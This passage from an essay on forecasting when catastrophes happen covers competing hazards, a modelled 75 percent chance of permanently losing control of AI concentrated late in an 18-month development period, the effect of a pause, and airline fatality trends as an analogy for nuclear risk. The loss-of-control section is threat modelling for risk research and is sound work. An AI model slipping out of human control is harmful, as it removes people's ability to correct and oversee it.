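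Garrabrant's remedy is to ask for the date in a model where the other catastrophe cannot occur. In Alice's case, this is the same as weighting each remaining future by one divided by the chance of having had no war by then, and it restores the 50 years. One commenter on the post gives an example where the usual question produces an odd result. Suppose some disaster would delay the first human landing on another planet. The worse the disaster, the later the expected date, until the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe. Then the condition excludes it, and the expected date jumps earlier.

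A competing hazard also makes the halfway year earlier, as the unrelated disaster added to Garwin's path showed. For an unlikely catastrophe whose hazard falls at a rate k, a constant competing hazard c adds to the rate of decline, because the chance that the catastrophe happens at time t becomes proportional to e^(−kt) × e^(−ct). The halfway point moves from about (ln 2)/k to about (ln 2)/(k + c). On Garwin's path, a 1 percent competing hazard moves the halfway point by only weeks, but for a hazard that falls by 1 percent a year, it cuts the halfway time from about 69 years to 35.

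Competing catastrophes have a much weaker pull on the halfway year in the forecasts above. In the rapid AI scenario, the median expert gave a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The difference corresponds to a competing hazard of only about 0.08 percent a year. Even if every other catastrophe prevented the AI one, the halfway year would still be 2050.

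But one catastrophe might not prevent another. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would leave nuclear weapons and computers in place, and might make a war more likely. Another commenter on Garrabrant's post objects to the example's assumption of independence because one catastrophe can make others more likely. Climate change can worsen a conflict, conflict raises the nuclear risk, and governments at war have more reason to rush new technology. If catastrophes tend to cause one another, removing one from the model should also lower the hazard of the rest, and neither Garrabrant's question nor the reweighting gives a simple answer.

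### A danger that comes at the end

In some models of AI development, the hazard rises until the end of the dangerous period. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) follows a single AI developer from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The chance of permanently losing control of AI along the way is 75 percent, as in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

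Gan divides the danger into state hazard and step hazard, much like Sandberg's state and transition risks. State hazard accrues each month that a model of a given capability is in use, and step hazard accrues with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. At full speed, each contributes half of the total. Slowing down adds months of state hazard but leaves step hazard unchanged, unless people use the extra time to make the models safer.

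Both parts grow with capability, and capability itself accelerates as computing power grows and AI speeds up the research. The first half of the capability range takes 15.1 months and the second takes 2.9, but the second accounts for three quarters of the hazard. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 (a rate in continuous time can exceed one). The following figures come from Gan's formulas.

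| Months elapsed | Probability accrued | Share of the 75% | Chance that a world still in control loses it in the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| 6 | 4% | 5% | 74% |
| 12 | 15% | 19% | 71% |
| 15.1 | 29% | 39% | 65% |
| 16.0 | 37.5% | 50% | 60% |
| 17.7 | 67.5% | 90% | 23% |

A geometric decline would be badly misleading here. Fitted to the same starting hazard and the same 75 percent total, it puts the halfway point about ten years away instead of 16 months. It would also make a period without a catastrophe far too reassuring. After one such year, a world on Gan's path still has a 71 percent chance of a catastrophe, almost as high as at the start, and only six months to prevent it.

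The halfway point also depends on how fast people choose to go. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent and moves the halfway point from month 16 to month 28.5. The halfway point moves mostly because of the wait itself, while the probability falls because of the safety research done during the pause. Without that research, the pause would only postpone the same hazards and add some state hazard.

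None of this is evidence about when AI will be dangerous. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose to concentrate the hazard late in that period. *Agreements Have a Clock*, one of Gan's companion papers, calls the 75 percent an assumption. Another, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also uses a total of 25 percent. With the same shape of hazard, that would move the halfway point only to month 16.8, so the timing comes almost entirely from the assumed shape. In the model, the danger also ends at month 18, and the months are counted from a milestone whose date nobody knows. Converting the halfway point to a calendar year would require a separate forecast for that milestone.

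### Has any real risk fallen steadily for decades?

Passengers' risk of dying on a commercial flight has fallen. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated deaths per passenger boarding worldwide since 1968, and MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* lists their results. The yearly falls in the table are calculated from the midpoint of one period to the midpoint of the next.

| Period | Deaths per boarding | Average yearly fall since the previous period |
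|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 7.3% |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 5.4% |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 7.0% |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 10.2% |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 7.1% |

Over the whole period the risk fell by about 7.4 percent a year, a reduction factor of roughly 0.93. The decline stayed very close to geometric for half a century. The figures show no sign of the irreducible level of risk that Barnett says one might expect.

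Single years are much less regular. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) measures fatality risk per million flights, weighting each accident by the share of people on board who died. According to IATA (2026), this risk rose from 0.06 in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, mainly because of a few accidents, including the Air India crash that killed 241 people on board. Over longer periods, the fatal accident rate has kept falling by about 5 percent a year, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. A forecaster who used only 2024 and 2025 would wrongly conclude that flying was rapidly becoming more dangerous.

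The rate of all accidents, fatal or not, has hardly changed. IATA's *Safety Report* (2026) gives 1.27 per million flights over the last five years and 1.31 over the last ten. The rate may be near a floor, but the definition of an accident partly explains the stability. An accident counts if the damage exceeds $1 million or a tenth of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. IATA has not adjusted the dollar threshold for inflation since 2005, so milder accidents have entered the count over time.

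If the risk of nuclear war started at 1 percent a year and fell by a steady 7 percent a year, like the risk of flying, the eventual probability would be 13 percent, the halfway year 10 and the ninety-percent year 31. On Garwin's path, the corresponding figures are 5 percent, year 4 and year 11. Even within the table's range, the halfway year varies a good deal, from year 12 if the risk falls by 5.4 percent a year to year 7 if it falls by 10.2 percent.

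A more basic problem with borrowing the airlines' reduction factor is that flying became safer through thousands of failures that the industry survived. Airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Most killed no one, and investigators can learn from each one. People trying to prevent a nuclear war can study near misses, some of which are still secret, but they can't learn which precautions work by going through several wars.
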